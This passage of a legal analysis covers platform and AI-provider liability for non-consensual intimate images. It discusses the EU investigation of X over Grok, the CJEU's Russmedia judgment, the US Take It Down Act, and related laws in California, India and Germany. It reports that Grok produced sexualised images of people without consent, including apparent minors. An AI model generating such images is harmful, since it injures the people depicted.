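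The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok in January 2026. X faces a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue if it has broken the Digital Services Act (Fortune, 2026). The investigation was still open in early December, when the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle published the main findings of a forthcoming study. Her central finding, in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), is that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions or assesses Grok. The reports treat the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and limiting minors' access to the platform. In one report, X calls child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classes its spread as a "low risk item".

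The legal question is whether X had to include Grok in its annual reports. X could argue that Grok is a separate service from a separate company, and that the Act requires a platform to assess only its own service. Vergnolle examined the corporate and technical links and found three versions of Grok, some more closely tied to X than others. She concludes that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and so belonged in the reports. That seems right for the @grok account, which answered in X's threads and posted to X's feed, but is less clear for the standalone app. Apart from the annual reports, X also had to carry out an assessment before 24 December if opening the editor to every user that day counts as a feature with a critical effect on the risks.

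Vergnolle is less careful about the numbers. She describes the 23,000 images as child sexual abuse material, but the estimate was of sexualised images that appeared to depict children. Her wider argument does not depend on that description. She doubts that Europe needs its new ban on nudification tools, which took effect in the same week, as much as it needs to enforce existing duties. But enforcement would not fully replace the ban, because the systemic risk rules apply only to very large platforms and search engines, and most nudification tools are neither.

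Even a large fine would go to public funds. A user who suffers loss because a platform broke the Act may seek compensation under Article 54, but she must go to court herself. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, is investigating X under the Online Safety Act, but that inquiry also concerns the platform's duties, not damages for the people in the pictures.

A court in Amsterdam acted more directly by ordering an end to Grok's sexualised images of people who had not consented, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance. Where the order covers the output of the group's own model, it does not conflict with the EU's ban on general monitoring, because the companies can comply by changing Grok, without searching what their users upload.

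## Russmedia: a false advertisement copied to other sites

The companies behind Grok can comply with the Amsterdam order by changing their model, but a site that only hosts users' posts does not have that option. The European hosting safe harbour lets such a site wait for a complaint before it acts. On 2 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held, in a case about a Romanian classified-ads site, that this safe harbour does not exempt sites from their duties under data protection law. The case did not involve AI. Somebody had used a woman's real photographs in a false advertisement. The judgment matters for AI outputs because the Court asked whether the woman had agreed to the publication, and a fake made with a model raises the same question.

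### The advertisement and the Romanian courts

In *X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025), the CJEU considered an advertisement that an unidentified person placed on publi24.ro on 1 August 2018, about two months after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. The site let anyone advertise goods or services, free or for a fee, without giving a name. The advertisement falsely presented a woman, identified only as X, as offering sexual services, and included her telephone number and photographs from her social media accounts. Russmedia Digital, which owned the site, removed it less than an hour after she complained. By then other sites had copied it in full, naming the original source, and she could not get it removed from them.

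Russmedia had quickly done what the safe harbour requires of a host, but X still sued over her image, honour, reputation and privacy and over the unlawful use of her personal data. The court of first instance in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000 for non-material damage (harm such as distress rather than lost money). A specialised court in Cluj reversed the decision on appeal, holding that Russmedia had merely hosted someone else's advertisement, had no duty to check what it stored, and was not at fault for the spread because it had acted so fast.

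X then went to the Cluj Court of Appeal, whose decision would be final. Its judges noticed that the site's terms disclaimed ownership of the advertisements but reserved the right to copy, distribute, modify and translate them, pass them to partners and remove them at any time without a valid reason. They also doubted that a site should be able to wait for a complaint before acting against such plainly unlawful content. In June 2023 they asked the CJEU whether the safe harbour covered such a site, whether it had to check advertisers and their advertisements before publication, and whether it had to make the advertisements harder to copy.

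### The Advocate General's narrower answer

In important cases an advocate general, an independent adviser to the Court, proposes a solution that the judges are free to reject. Advocate General Szpunar's *Conclusions de l'avocat général* (2025) would have left the safe harbour mostly intact. According to the CJEU's press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-492/23* (2025), he thought that a marketplace such as Russmedia's could keep its exemption if it met the usual condition of neutrality.

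Szpunar gave the site two roles under data protection law. A *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, while a *processor* only handles the data on a controller's behalf. He regarded Russmedia as a processor of the data inside the advertisements, so it did not have to check them systematically before publication. He regarded it as a controller of the data about its registered advertisers, so it had to verify who they were. On this view, X might have learned whom to sue but would have had little claim against the site.

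### Why the Court found the site to be a controller

The judges agreed with Szpunar about identity checks but disagreed with almost all the reasoning behind his conclusion. A photograph and a telephone number identify a person, and a claim that she sells sex concerns her sex life. Article 9 of the GDPR gives special protection to such *sensitive data*, which also includes data on health, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin. The claim was false, but the Court held that false information about somebody's sex life is still sensitive data. Putting it on a web page is a use of it, which the GDPR calls "processing".

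Under the Court's earlier cases, a controller is anyone who influences the processing of personal data for their own purposes and so helps determine why and how it happens. The stranger who wrote the advertisement was clearly a controller. Several parties can be controllers of the same publication even if they have not agreed on anything, do not all have access to the data and do not bear equal responsibility.

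Russmedia helped to decide *why* the data went online because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes. The Court inferred this largely from the terms of use, which gave the company considerable freedom to exploit what its customers posted. The Court did not find that Russmedia had used that freedom on the advertisement about X. Russmedia did not share the stranger's wish to harm X, but it shared the purpose of making the advertisement public. By accepting anonymous advertisements, it also made it easier to publish her data without her consent.

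By providing the site, the company also helped to decide how the advertisement was published. The Court added that a marketplace has a decisive influence on publication when it sets the headings, presentation, duration or order of advertisements. It made no difference that Russmedia had no say in the text and did not know it was false.

### What the site must do before publication

A controller must be able to prove that it publishes personal data lawfully. For sensitive data, that usually means proving that the person gave explicit consent. The Court concluded that a marketplace in Russmedia's position must do three things before an advertisement appears:

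- identify advertisements that contain sensitive data;
- collect and verify the advertiser's identity, to see whether the advertiser is the person the data describe;
- refuse to publish if it is somebody else, unless the advertiser can show that the person explicitly consented or that another exception in Article 9 applies.

These duties fall on an operator that knows, or ought to know, that users are generally liable to post such advertisements, and they begin when the operator designs the service. The rule still allows advertisements for sexual services, because somebody who advertises her own may consent by placing the advertisement. The Court also reasoned that the operator must check identities because joint controllers have to agree who is responsible for what, and an operator cannot make that agreement with an advertiser whose name it does not know.

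If the site had screened for offers of sexual services in August 2018, the software would have flagged the advertisement and the site would have asked for identification. The stranger would have had to reveal himself, give up or forge an identity document. Russmedia's prompt removal was a complete defence under the safe harbour, but under the GDPR the publication was already unlawful and removal could only limit the damage.

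### The duty to hinder copying

The Court also held that Article 32 of the GDPR, on the security of processing, requires a site that publishes sensitive data to consider every available technical measure that could block copying. Lawyers usually associate that article with hacked databases. The Court reasoned that people lose control of their data once others can copy them freely, and that the right to erasure then has little effect.

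Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, not a guaranteed result. Copying by other sites does not prove that the original site's precautions were inadequate, and the operator may bring evidence that they were adequate. The Court left that assessment to the judges in Cluj. Linklaters' *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms?* points out that the Court did not say what measures would suffice. A site can obstruct automated copying, or show pictures and telephone numbers only to people who have logged in, but it cannot stop a visitor from taking a screenshot. The duty is most useful against bulk copying, which may be how the advertisement about X spread.

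Nobody had established how the copies came about. The Court said that if Russmedia had passed the advertisement to partner sites under a contract, it would in principle be the sole controller of that transfer and would not share responsibility for it. A less ambitious GDPR rule may help victims more. Under Article 17, a controller that has made data public and has to erase them must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that the person wants the copies removed.

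### Why the safe harbour did not help

The e-commerce directive and the GDPR each seemed to give priority to the other. The directive of 2000, which contained the safe harbour in 2018, excludes questions that data protection law covers. The GDPR is "without prejudice" to the directive, and expressly to its liability rules for intermediaries. The Court reconciled them by holding that a host may still rely on the safe harbour for matters other than data protection, but not to excuse a breach of the GDPR.

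The Cluj judges must now work out which parts of the €7,000 in damages depend on data protection. The sum covered harm to X's image, honour and reputation as well as the misuse of her data, and Russmedia can still invoke its exemption against the parts that do not depend on data protection. The Court also said in one sentence, without further explanation, that an obligation to comply with the GDPR does not fall under the ban on general monitoring duties.

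The Digital Services Act is worded a little differently. It leaves data protection law unaffected, whereas the directive did not apply to data protection at all. Linklaters thinks the result will probably be the same.

### The criticism and the reply

Techdirt's *EU's Top Court Just Made It Literally Impossible* (2025), published two days after the judgment, makes the most drastic criticism, arguing that nobody can now lawfully run a site in the EU that hosts users' posts. Academic critics have been calmer but share part of the concern. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) stresses that the Court exposed a company to liability even though it had met its notice-and-takedown obligations.

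Critics object in part that the ruling would make almost every host a controller, because any site has headings and an order of display, and most earn money from what users post. Defenders reply that the Court relied on the terms and design of one marketplace. A commentary on LexBlog warns against overstating the judgment as a precedent, because the Court applied a broad idea of the controller to very specific facts. Tech Policy Press' *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia’s Reach in European Courts* gives other platforms grounds for arguing that the duties do not apply to them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* says the ruling consistently combines old principles and adds no fundamentally new one.

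The reply is only partly convincing. The Court did say that an operator becomes a controller by publishing for commercial purposes that "go beyond the mere provision of a service", and a volunteer-run forum with modest terms may well not meet that test. But a company can easily rewrite its terms, and it would be strange if X's protection depended on whether it had done so. If the business model is what counts, most large platforms are in the same position as Russmedia. The claim that the ruling adds nothing new also helps the critics, because well-established principles are harder to confine to one site.

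Critics also say that the new duties resemble the general monitoring that EU law forbids. The work involved does seem similar, since a site cannot find the advertisements that contain sensitive data without examining all of them. The Court could have answered that the directive restricted member states, while the GDPR is an EU regulation, but it did not. Many sites would comply by filtering uploads automatically, as the German law firm Loschelder expects in *EuGH* (2026).

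Outside advertising, the most serious objection concerns anonymous speech. Sensitive data include health and religion as well as sex, so a person who writes on a forum under a pseudonym about her brother's psychosis, or about the treatment of her parish priest, publishes sensitive data about somebody else. Applied literally, the Court's three steps would require the forum to learn her name and ask for her brother's consent or some other legal ground. Requiring everybody to identify themselves would do much more harm than requiring it only of advertisers.

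### How authorities and courts applied it in 2026

On the day of the judgment, the data protection authorities of Berlin and Hamburg told platform operators to check whether they were controllers under the Court's criteria (BlnBDI and HmbBfDI, 2025). Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, called the consequences very far-reaching. In May 2026 his office, the German data protection authority responsible for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google's reviews, published its detailed reading of the judgment, *Praxisfolgen des Russmedia-Urteils* (HmbBfDI, 2026).

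The paper treats social networks as controllers if they spread personal content in their own interest, which they regularly do when they rank posts for profit. It also relies on the broad rights that these companies reserve in their terms. This second argument is weaker, because the licences the paper quotes are narrower than Russmedia's. Facebook's serves only to provide its products, and YouTube's is limited to operating and improving the service.

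The Hamburg authority distinguishes platforms' duties by who is posting. Once somebody reports an unlawful item, the platform must remove it and take reasonable measures against recognisably identical ones, which German lawyers call *notice and sweep*. The authority applies this duty to other grave violations as well as those involving sensitive data. For commercial accounts and those of organisations, platforms must also take precautions before publication, which can include checking identities. For private users, the authority generally rejects advance screening and compulsory identification, because delays and wrongful blocking would damage freedom of expression. The Court did not draw this line in *Russmedia*, but it had said in *L'Oréal* (2011) that a marketplace must make sellers identifiable when they act in the course of trade rather than as private individuals. The compromise is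 sensible, though other authorities and courts need not follow it.

German courts have moved slowly. In January 2026 a Munich appeal court granted an urgent application against a social network over a fake profile (OLG München's *Erfolgreicher Eilantrag gegen Hostprovider wegen eines Fakeprofils* (2026)). The court relied on the victim's rights to their name, image and personality, not on data protection law, and the network had to act only after a complaint. The Hamburg paper also reported no lower German court that had required platforms to check content before a violation was reported.

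The test case is the politician Renate Künast's suit against Meta over a doctored image that attributed an invented remark to her. Meta removed the image on request but refused to stop similar posts in future. Künast won in the lower courts, and the Federal Court of Justice then suspended the case to wait for *Russmedia*. It had still not ruled in June, when Loschelder wrote that the standards for an anonymous advertising site do not necessarily apply to Facebook. heise online's *Digital Cleaning Crew* reports a separate ruling by the same court, published on 31 March, on a publisher's own false report about the singer Helene Fischer. The court held that a claim for removal extends to copies and archived versions, such as those in the Wayback Machine. The publisher's duty to pursue copies rests on its responsibility for its own story and arises after publication, whereas Russmedia must obstruct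 copying from the start.

The CJEU has also narrowed hosts' exemption from liability in two judgments under the old directive, which Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026) describe in *When Hosting Becomes Doing*. On 16 June, in *WebGroup Czech Republic and Coyote System*, the Court ruled that a host whose algorithms determine which user information reaches the public can have so much control over that information that it loses the exemption. On 16 July, in *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, it denied Google the exemption for YouTube channels with which Google shares revenue after examining their content. *Russmedia* leaves a host its exemption for claims outside data protection, but under these rulings the host may lose that too. Baneke and colleagues see a tension with the duties that the Digital Services Act imposes on the largest platforms, since a company that actively manages risks finds it harder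 to appear neutral. The June ruling has drawn criticism as strong as *Russmedia* did. FitzGerald (2026), in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg*, argues that it quietly guts Europe's equivalent of Section 230 and that the Court owes an explanation.

### The same reasoning applied to an AI-made picture

The fake in the invented example shows a real woman naked in a scene that never took place. Under the Court's reasoning about false data, a picture that identifies her is personal data even if a model made up her body. It is less certain that every such picture is *sensitive* data. The advertisement said that X sold sex, and a fake sexual act is close to that, but a fake in a bikini may reveal nothing about anyone's sex life. The Court reads the category broadly, to include what a viewer can deduce, so a fake nude probably falls within it. If it does not, a controller still needs a legal ground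 for publishing the picture, though the Court laid down its three steps only for sensitive data.

For a classified-ads site, very little would change. If the man puts the fake into an advertisement like X's, the site must stop it before publication. It has to find out who is shown and whether she agreed, so it does not have to rely on AI detection, which is unreliable. Checking that the advertiser is the woman shown is harder. Comparing a face with an identity document may involve biometric data, which are also sensitive, and someone who can generate a nude may also be able to generate a convincing identity document. Many sites may stop accepting intimate pictures instead.

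If courts adopt the Hamburg reading and the man uses a private account, a social network would probably not have to check his post in advance. Once the colleague complains, the network, as a controller, would have to act against reposts of the same fake as well as the post she reported. Automated matching can find the same file again, even after somebody has cropped it, but it works less well when the man asks the model for ten new versions with different poses and backgrounds. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, a 2019 case about Facebook, the CJEU held that a court may order a platform to remove equivalent content only where the platform need not make its own independent assessment. The colleague might therefore have to report each new version.

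An AI service that publishes its outputs, in a public gallery or through an account like @grok, would face the heaviest duties. It is easier to call such a service a controller than it was with Russmedia, because it chose the model, altered the woman's photograph and displayed the result. The hosting safe harbour would probably have been of little use to it anyway, since a Munich court held in May 2026 that a search engine's AI overviews are its own content (LG München I (2026)). The three steps would also be easier for such a company. The instruction, the photograph and the finished picture all pass through its systems before anyone else sees them, so it can refuse when a user asks for a sexual image of a real person and cannot show that person's consent. *Russmedia* concerned publication, so it applies less directly to a service that returns the picture only to the man, but altering a photograph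 of an identifiable person is itself processing under the GDPR.

If the service breaks these duties, the colleague can claim compensation under Article 82, and the service avoids liability only by proving that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. The discussion of xAI's lawsuit against a user covers how several controllers share the compensation. The gallery site that copied the fake would also be a controller, more clearly than Russmedia was, because it selected the picture itself. But such sites often have no known owner or no assets in the EU, so the first publisher's duty to hinder copying is more useful to her than a claim against them.

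## The Take It Down Act: removal within 48 hours

After *Russmedia*, some European sites must check a post before they publish it. The US Congress kept notice and takedown but added a deadline. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent. That part took effect at once, as the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains. The act also requires platforms to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a request from the person in it, and gave them a year to prepare.

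### The crime of publishing

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers real pictures and *digital forgeries*. A digital forgery is an intimate picture of an identifiable person that somebody made or altered with software, including AI, and that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. Knowingly publishing a forgery of an adult online is a crime if four things are true:

- she did not consent to its publication;
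- she had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- it does not show a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to harm her, or did harm her.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a child and the publisher meant to humiliate the child or arouse someone. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult carries up to eighteen months. The court must also order the offender to compensate the victim and give up any proceeds.

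The man in the invented example meets all four conditions, because he posted a convincing nude of a private person under her own name. If he had kept the picture on his phone, he would have committed no crime under this Act, which does not make it an offence to request or generate such an image. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) calls this a loophole and notes that Britain, South Korea and Australia have made it a crime to create such images.

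An AI provider commits the offence only if it "knowingly" publishes a picture, which would be hard to prove if software posted it and no employee had seen it. Congress also extended an older defence to the new offence. The defence protects companies that only provide access or a connection, but not anyone who creates the content, so it would be of little help to the company behind an account like @grok.

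Prosecutors have begun to use the criminal part of the Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*, about a year after the Act became law they charged Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez in Brooklyn with posting thousands of AI-made sexual images and videos. The victims included celebrities, elected officials and people the defendants knew. In June 2026 the government seized the domain names CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, where visitors could browse hundreds of thousands of fakes of famous women by tags such as "rape" and "slave". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, Italian police had alerted the Americans to the site, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. The operators of a site like the gallery in the example may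 ignore every complaint, so seizing its domain name may be the only remedy that works.

### Which services must remove pictures

The removal duty falls on a *covered platform*, which is a website, app or online service that serves the public. To be covered, the service must also either primarily provide a forum for content from its users, or publish, host or make available non-consensual intimate pictures in the regular course of its business. Social networks meet the first condition, and galleries of such pictures meet the second. The definition excludes internet access providers, email, and sites such as online newspapers that mainly show material they chose themselves. It sets no minimum size and includes non-profit organisations. The Act does not define "primarily", and ZwillGen's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* (2026) warns that collaboration tools and hosting services might count as forums.

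A standalone image generator doesn't fit the definition of a covered platform well, because a service that returns a picture only to its customer is not much of a forum, and a general-purpose service doesn't trade in non-consensual nudes. Nudification tools come closer, since they sell such pictures. On 20 May 2026, the day after the removal duty began, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that enforces it, wrote to 12 companies it identified as offering these tools. In the FTC's letter (2026), an official stated that staff had "reason to believe" the recipient was a covered platform without a removal process, but that this was not a formal finding.

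The FTC's theory is more convincing for tools that display their results in a public gallery than for tools that deliver a fake to one customer. A person can demand removal only of a picture "published on the covered platform", and a company that delivers a fake to one customer may have published nothing. That company could set up a complaints form and comply with the Act while continuing to sell fakes.

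Search engines probably fall outside the definition too. They help people find pictures on other sites, which is a way of making them available, but it would be a stretch to say that making intimate images available is a regular part of their business. According to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*, written for privacy professionals, the definition seems to apply to each service, not to the company as a whole. YouTube can therefore be a covered platform while Google Search, which has the same owner, is not. The FTC (2026) wrote to Alphabet and Microsoft, among other companies, about the deadline, but both also run forums, so the letters do not settle whether the Act covers search. Google Search accepts requests to remove intimate images, and Harlan and colleagues examined its reporting system and those of six other services. If the Act does not cover Google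 Search, Google can change that process or its speed whenever it likes.

Congress took its definition of an intimate picture from a 2022 statute, which broadly requires the picture to show nudity or sexual activity. Many of the Grok pictures from January 2026 put women in bikinis, so X would not have had to remove those pictures under the Act even if the removal duty had already applied.

### One notice, from Friday to Sunday

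Suppose the colleague finds the fake on the social network at 9 p.m. on a Friday. The platform must explain its removal process in plain language, where she can easily find it. She does not need an account, according to the FTC's guidance for businesses. Her written request must include her signature, which can be electronic; enough information to locate the picture, such as a link; a short statement that she believes in good faith that it appeared without her consent; and her contact details. The Act does not require her to swear an oath or prove her identity.

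The 48 hours begin when a victim sends the platform a removal request. If she forgets to include the link to the content, the platform may be able to treat the request as invalid, and the 48 hours would not begin. The FTC recommends that platforms give each request a number and let the sender track its progress, but the statute doesn't require that.

On Saturday a moderator or software examines the picture. It clearly shows a naked woman, and her profile may confirm who she is. Nobody at the company can know whether she consented, so the moderator can rely only on her word and the circumstances, here an account using her name to post a nude. The Act requires removal "as soon as possible" and within 48 hours, so a platform that has confirmed the facts on Saturday morning should not wait until Sunday night.

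During the same 48 hours the platform must "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". Platforms usually do this by computing a *hash*, a short string of characters that identifies the file, and searching for files with the same hash. An ordinary hash changes completely if even one pixel is different. Other kinds of hash still match a cropped picture, but a company could reasonably argue that a cropped picture is not an identical copy. A new version from the same model is certainly not identical, so removing it requires a new request.

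The word "known" is also awkward, because a company cannot know of a copy until it looks. The FTC interprets the duty to mean that platforms must find duplicates themselves, without waiting for victims to report each one. It only asks platforms to consider using hashes to block later uploads of the same file. That is weaker than the notice and sweep that the Hamburg authority expects of social networks.

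The platform must remove the picture and its known copies by 9.20 pm on Sunday. Harlan and colleagues found that reporting systems sometimes hide a picture only from the person who complained, so the colleague cannot always check that it is gone. If the picture is still up, she can report the platform at TakeItDown.ftc.gov, or a friend can do so with her permission, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). She cannot sue the platform under the Act, and any penalty goes to the government.

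Her request has no effect on the gallery site, which needs its own notice. The FTC suggests that platforms share hashes of the images with StopNCII.org for adults and with a service of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children for minors, so that other companies can recognise the file. Sharing is voluntary and doesn't affect sites that refuse to take part, but it may do more than the deadline to limit the spread of a picture that is already circulating.

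The AI service that made the fake has no duty under this part of the Act unless it also runs a public forum or deals in such pictures as a business. It does not have to delete the colleague's photograph or refuse the man's next request, so he could have more fakes to post by Monday.

The victim is better protected if the service posts its own output, as @grok did on X. The removal duty applies to any intimate picture published on a covered platform, whoever posted it, so X cannot avoid the duty by arguing about whether the user or the model was the author.

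### What the FTC has done since May 2026

The FTC treats a failure to comply as a breach of a consumer protection rule, with a civil penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation. Under the general statute on such rules, each day of a continuing failure is a separate violation, so ignoring one valid request for ten days could in theory cost more than half a million dollars. The FTC must show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the rule, which the warning letters make easier to prove.

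The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) told platforms to be ready to demonstrate their compliance and said that the agency was already investigating violations. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group that lobbied for the law, says emphatically in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* that the law is being enforced. Its first example is the seizure of the two domain names, which came under the criminal part of the law. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have sued any platform over a missed deadline.

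It is hard to judge how well the deadline works, because Congress did not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they refuse or how long they take. Harlan and colleagues consider this a serious omission. They also found that most of the seven services they examined left a reported picture visible while reviewing the complaint, although the services could have hidden it first.

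### False notices and lawful pictures

Critics of the law include the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the national helpline for victims of intimate-image abuse. It objects that the law has no safeguards against false complaints and is "highly susceptible to abuse", as Harlan and colleagues report.

The platform's incentives make this worse. A platform can be penalized for leaving up an unlawful picture, while the Act protects it from any claim over a picture it removed in good faith, even if the picture turns out to be lawful. This protection applies only if the unlawful publication is "apparent" from the facts or circumstances. ZwillGen, a law firm, points out that this implies some examination of the picture, whereas the duty to remove it might begin as soon as a request contains the four required items. If so, a platform could have to remove a picture because the request is complete,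 without being sure of the protection. However, the FTC's guidance tells companies to explain to the sender why they did *not* remove something, which suggests that they may examine a picture before deciding.

The removal part also lacks the exceptions in the criminal part. A newspaper's photograph of a politician in a compromising situation may be a matter of public concern, which would make publishing it legal under the criminal part, but the politician can still ask a social network to remove it. A careful platform could refuse the request as invalid, but few companies will take that risk for one user's post.

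The Act gives the person who posted the picture no right to object. Congress had good reason not to copy the counter-notice in section 512 of the Copyright Act, which would let an abuser force his victim to choose between going to court under her own name and seeing the picture return. But Congress could still have required platforms to tell the poster about the removal and hear an appeal while the picture stays down, which would protect a satirist or a journalist with little harm to the victim. It could also have penalised people who knowingly send false requests, as copyright law does.

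Nobody has published data on false notices under the new Act, so the best evidence comes from copyright. According to Van der Sar's *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*, Reddit received 66,221 copyright notices about 465,803 items in the first half of 2026. It rejected 30% of the notices and removed 55% of the items. Users sent 688 counter-notices. Reddit found 221 of them valid and restored 599 items, about one in every 430 it had removed. That figure almost certainly understates the mistakes, since most people don't contest a removal. The 30% rejection rate doesn't measure dishonesty, because some rejected notices were probably just incomplete and others targeted lawful quotation, as when a religious organisation tried to remove two posts that criticised its internal announcement.

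Many other errors are harmless to speech but waste reviewers' time. In the second half of 2025, Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, processed 838 AI-generated notices from one firm, Enforcity, that it could not act on because they named content it did not host. Automattic's *Transparency Report Update* (2026) suggests that Enforcity's clients pay by volume. Van der Sar, in *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*, found that most of the links reported in November by the largest sender of notices to Google were not in its search index.

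Microsoft, by contrast, accepted 99.71% of the 254.7 million links that copyright owners asked Bing to remove in the first half of 2026. That rate counts only requests that already met the legal requirements, which excludes the worst notices, so it doesn't prove that the notices were accurate overall.

Copyright notices are only partly comparable to reports of intimate pictures. Companies send copyright notices in bulk and for money, while most people who report a nude of themselves have no motive to lie. False reports will more likely come from people who want to silence a particular person, and platforms may find them harder to spot than Enforcity's because they arrive one at a time. A platform can restore a post it wrongly deleted, but if it leaves a fake online for a month, it cannot take back the copies people saved. Fast removal with little checking seems right for most nude pictures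 of private individuals, but the case for caution is much stronger for public figures.

Congress excluded email from the Act but not messaging apps, and the FTC lists messaging services among those the removal duty may cover. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company cannot search for copies. Digital rights groups fear that the law will push companies to weaken encryption or scan messages on people's phones. Companies have a fair argument that the law does not require this, because they must make only reasonable efforts to remove copies they know of, and a company that cannot read messages knows of very few. It is also doubtful that sending a picture to one person "publishes" it. But the Act does not expressly exempt private messages, and a cautious company might not rely on these arguments.

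### Why California's law failed

California imposed a similar duty for election deepfakes and lost in court. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a fake campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Two months later Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on deceptive election content. One, AB 2655, required platforms with at least a million users in California to remove certain fakes of candidates and election officials within 72 hours of a report, during set periods around elections. Kohls challenged the laws, as did X Corp., the video site Rumble and the satirical site The Babylon Bee.

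In August 2025, in *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez of the federal court in Sacramento held that Section 230 barred California from enforcing AB 2655. As in *Zeran*, requiring a platform to take down someone else's post treats it as the post's publisher, even if the duty begins only after a complaint. Mendez therefore did not have to decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment. He did strike down on First Amendment grounds the companion law, AB 2839, which targeted people who distribute such fakes.

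The Take It Down Act also requires platforms to remove other people's posts after a complaint, but Section 230 should not block it. Subsection (e) of Section 230 bars conflicting laws only at the state and local level. The same subsection exempts federal criminal law and specifically names section 223 of the Communications Act, where Congress placed the new crime.

The removal duty is civil, so Section 230's exception for federal criminal law does not cover it. Section 230 can defeat federal civil claims, and Congress did not write an exception for this one. But the two statutes have equal rank, and when federal statutes conflict, courts try to give effect to both. If they cannot, the later and more specific one usually prevails, which here is the Take It Down Act. If Section 230 defeated the removal duty, almost nothing would remain of it, because most covered platforms are by definition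 forums for other people's content. An identical California law would probably still fail, because Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws.

A platform that wants to overturn the Act therefore has a better chance under the First Amendment, which binds Congress as well as the states. The Act is easier to defend there than California's election laws, because it covers nudity and sexual acts and mostly doesn't apply to political satire. A challenge would probably begin with the Act's lack of an exception for matters of public concern.

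### India's two-hour limit

Other countries have adopted their own deadlines. According to Harlan and colleagues, an amendment to Britain's Crime and Policing Bill will match the American 48 hours. India set much shorter deadlines when it amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. Platforms there now have two hours, down from 24, to act on a person's complaint that a post shows them naked or in a sexual act, or impersonates them, including with an artificially altered picture. They have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content of any kind when a court or the government orders it.

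A platform that misses these limits risks losing its safe harbour under India's Information Technology Act, which would expose it to liability for the post itself. The American penalty is a fine, which does not affect the platform's Section 230 protection.

The shorter deadline has an advantage for the colleague, because a fake posted on Friday evening can reach most of her acquaintances before Sunday, and removal within two hours might stop that. But a small site has nobody on duty at three in the morning, so it would have to automatically delete whatever people report. That may be tolerable for nude pictures, where most complaints are probably genuine. Automatic deletion is much harder to defend under the three-hour rule, because the government can use that rule against its critics, and a platform has almost no time to consult a lawyer.

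The Indian rules also cover AI providers, which the American Act mostly doesn't. A service that offers tools for making synthetic pictures, audio or video must take reasonable technical steps to stop users from making unlawful ones, including intimate images made without consent, and must label the rest. If the man's AI service were in India, it could lose its safe harbour for failing to refuse his request, assuming it had one to begin with.

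## Google's AI answers: the search engine as author

Even if the social network removes the fake within 48 hours, a search for the colleague's name may still lead to the gallery site. The Take It Down Act probably doesn't cover search engines, so her rights against one depend on older law that courts developed for services that link to other people's pages. Google now also puts an answer written by its own model above the links in many searches. In 2026 a Munich court held Google responsible for two such answers that were false, and a Delaware court allowed a lawsuit over false statements by Google's chatbots to proceed.

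### Links and snippets

American search engines are well protected. Section 230 expressly covers services whose software can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or search it.

In 2016, a federal appeals court ruled for Google in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a case about a snippet, the few lines of text under a link in search results. In the results for Colin O'Kroley's name, a snippet showed the words "indecency with a child" just before his name. The linked page listed Texas court decisions one after another, and the words belonged to the entry above his. The court held that Google had not materially contributed to the misleading text by automatically shortening and reformatting it. Google also kept its protection even though it had left the snippet up after he complained. However, every word in that snippet came from the linked page, while an answer written by a model often includes words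 that don't appear in its sources.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service without saying whether it is a conduit, a cache or a host. The Act's preamble leaves that to be decided case by case. The classification matters to the colleague because, if Google Search were a cache, her complaint alone would not end its exemption from liability, and it would not need the reporting system that Article 16 requires of hosts. Google Search and Microsoft's Bing still have the Act's risk-assessment duties, because both are very large search engines.

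### Removing a result for a person's name

Data protection law gives Europeans a more direct remedy. Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer, complained that a search for his name still led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property over social security debts. In *Google Spain* (2014) the CJEU held that a search engine is a controller of the personal data in its results. It must therefore remove a link from the results for a person's name if the information is inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, even if the page is lawful and stays online. It may refuse if the public's interest in finding the page outweighs the person's rights, for instance because the person has a role in public life.

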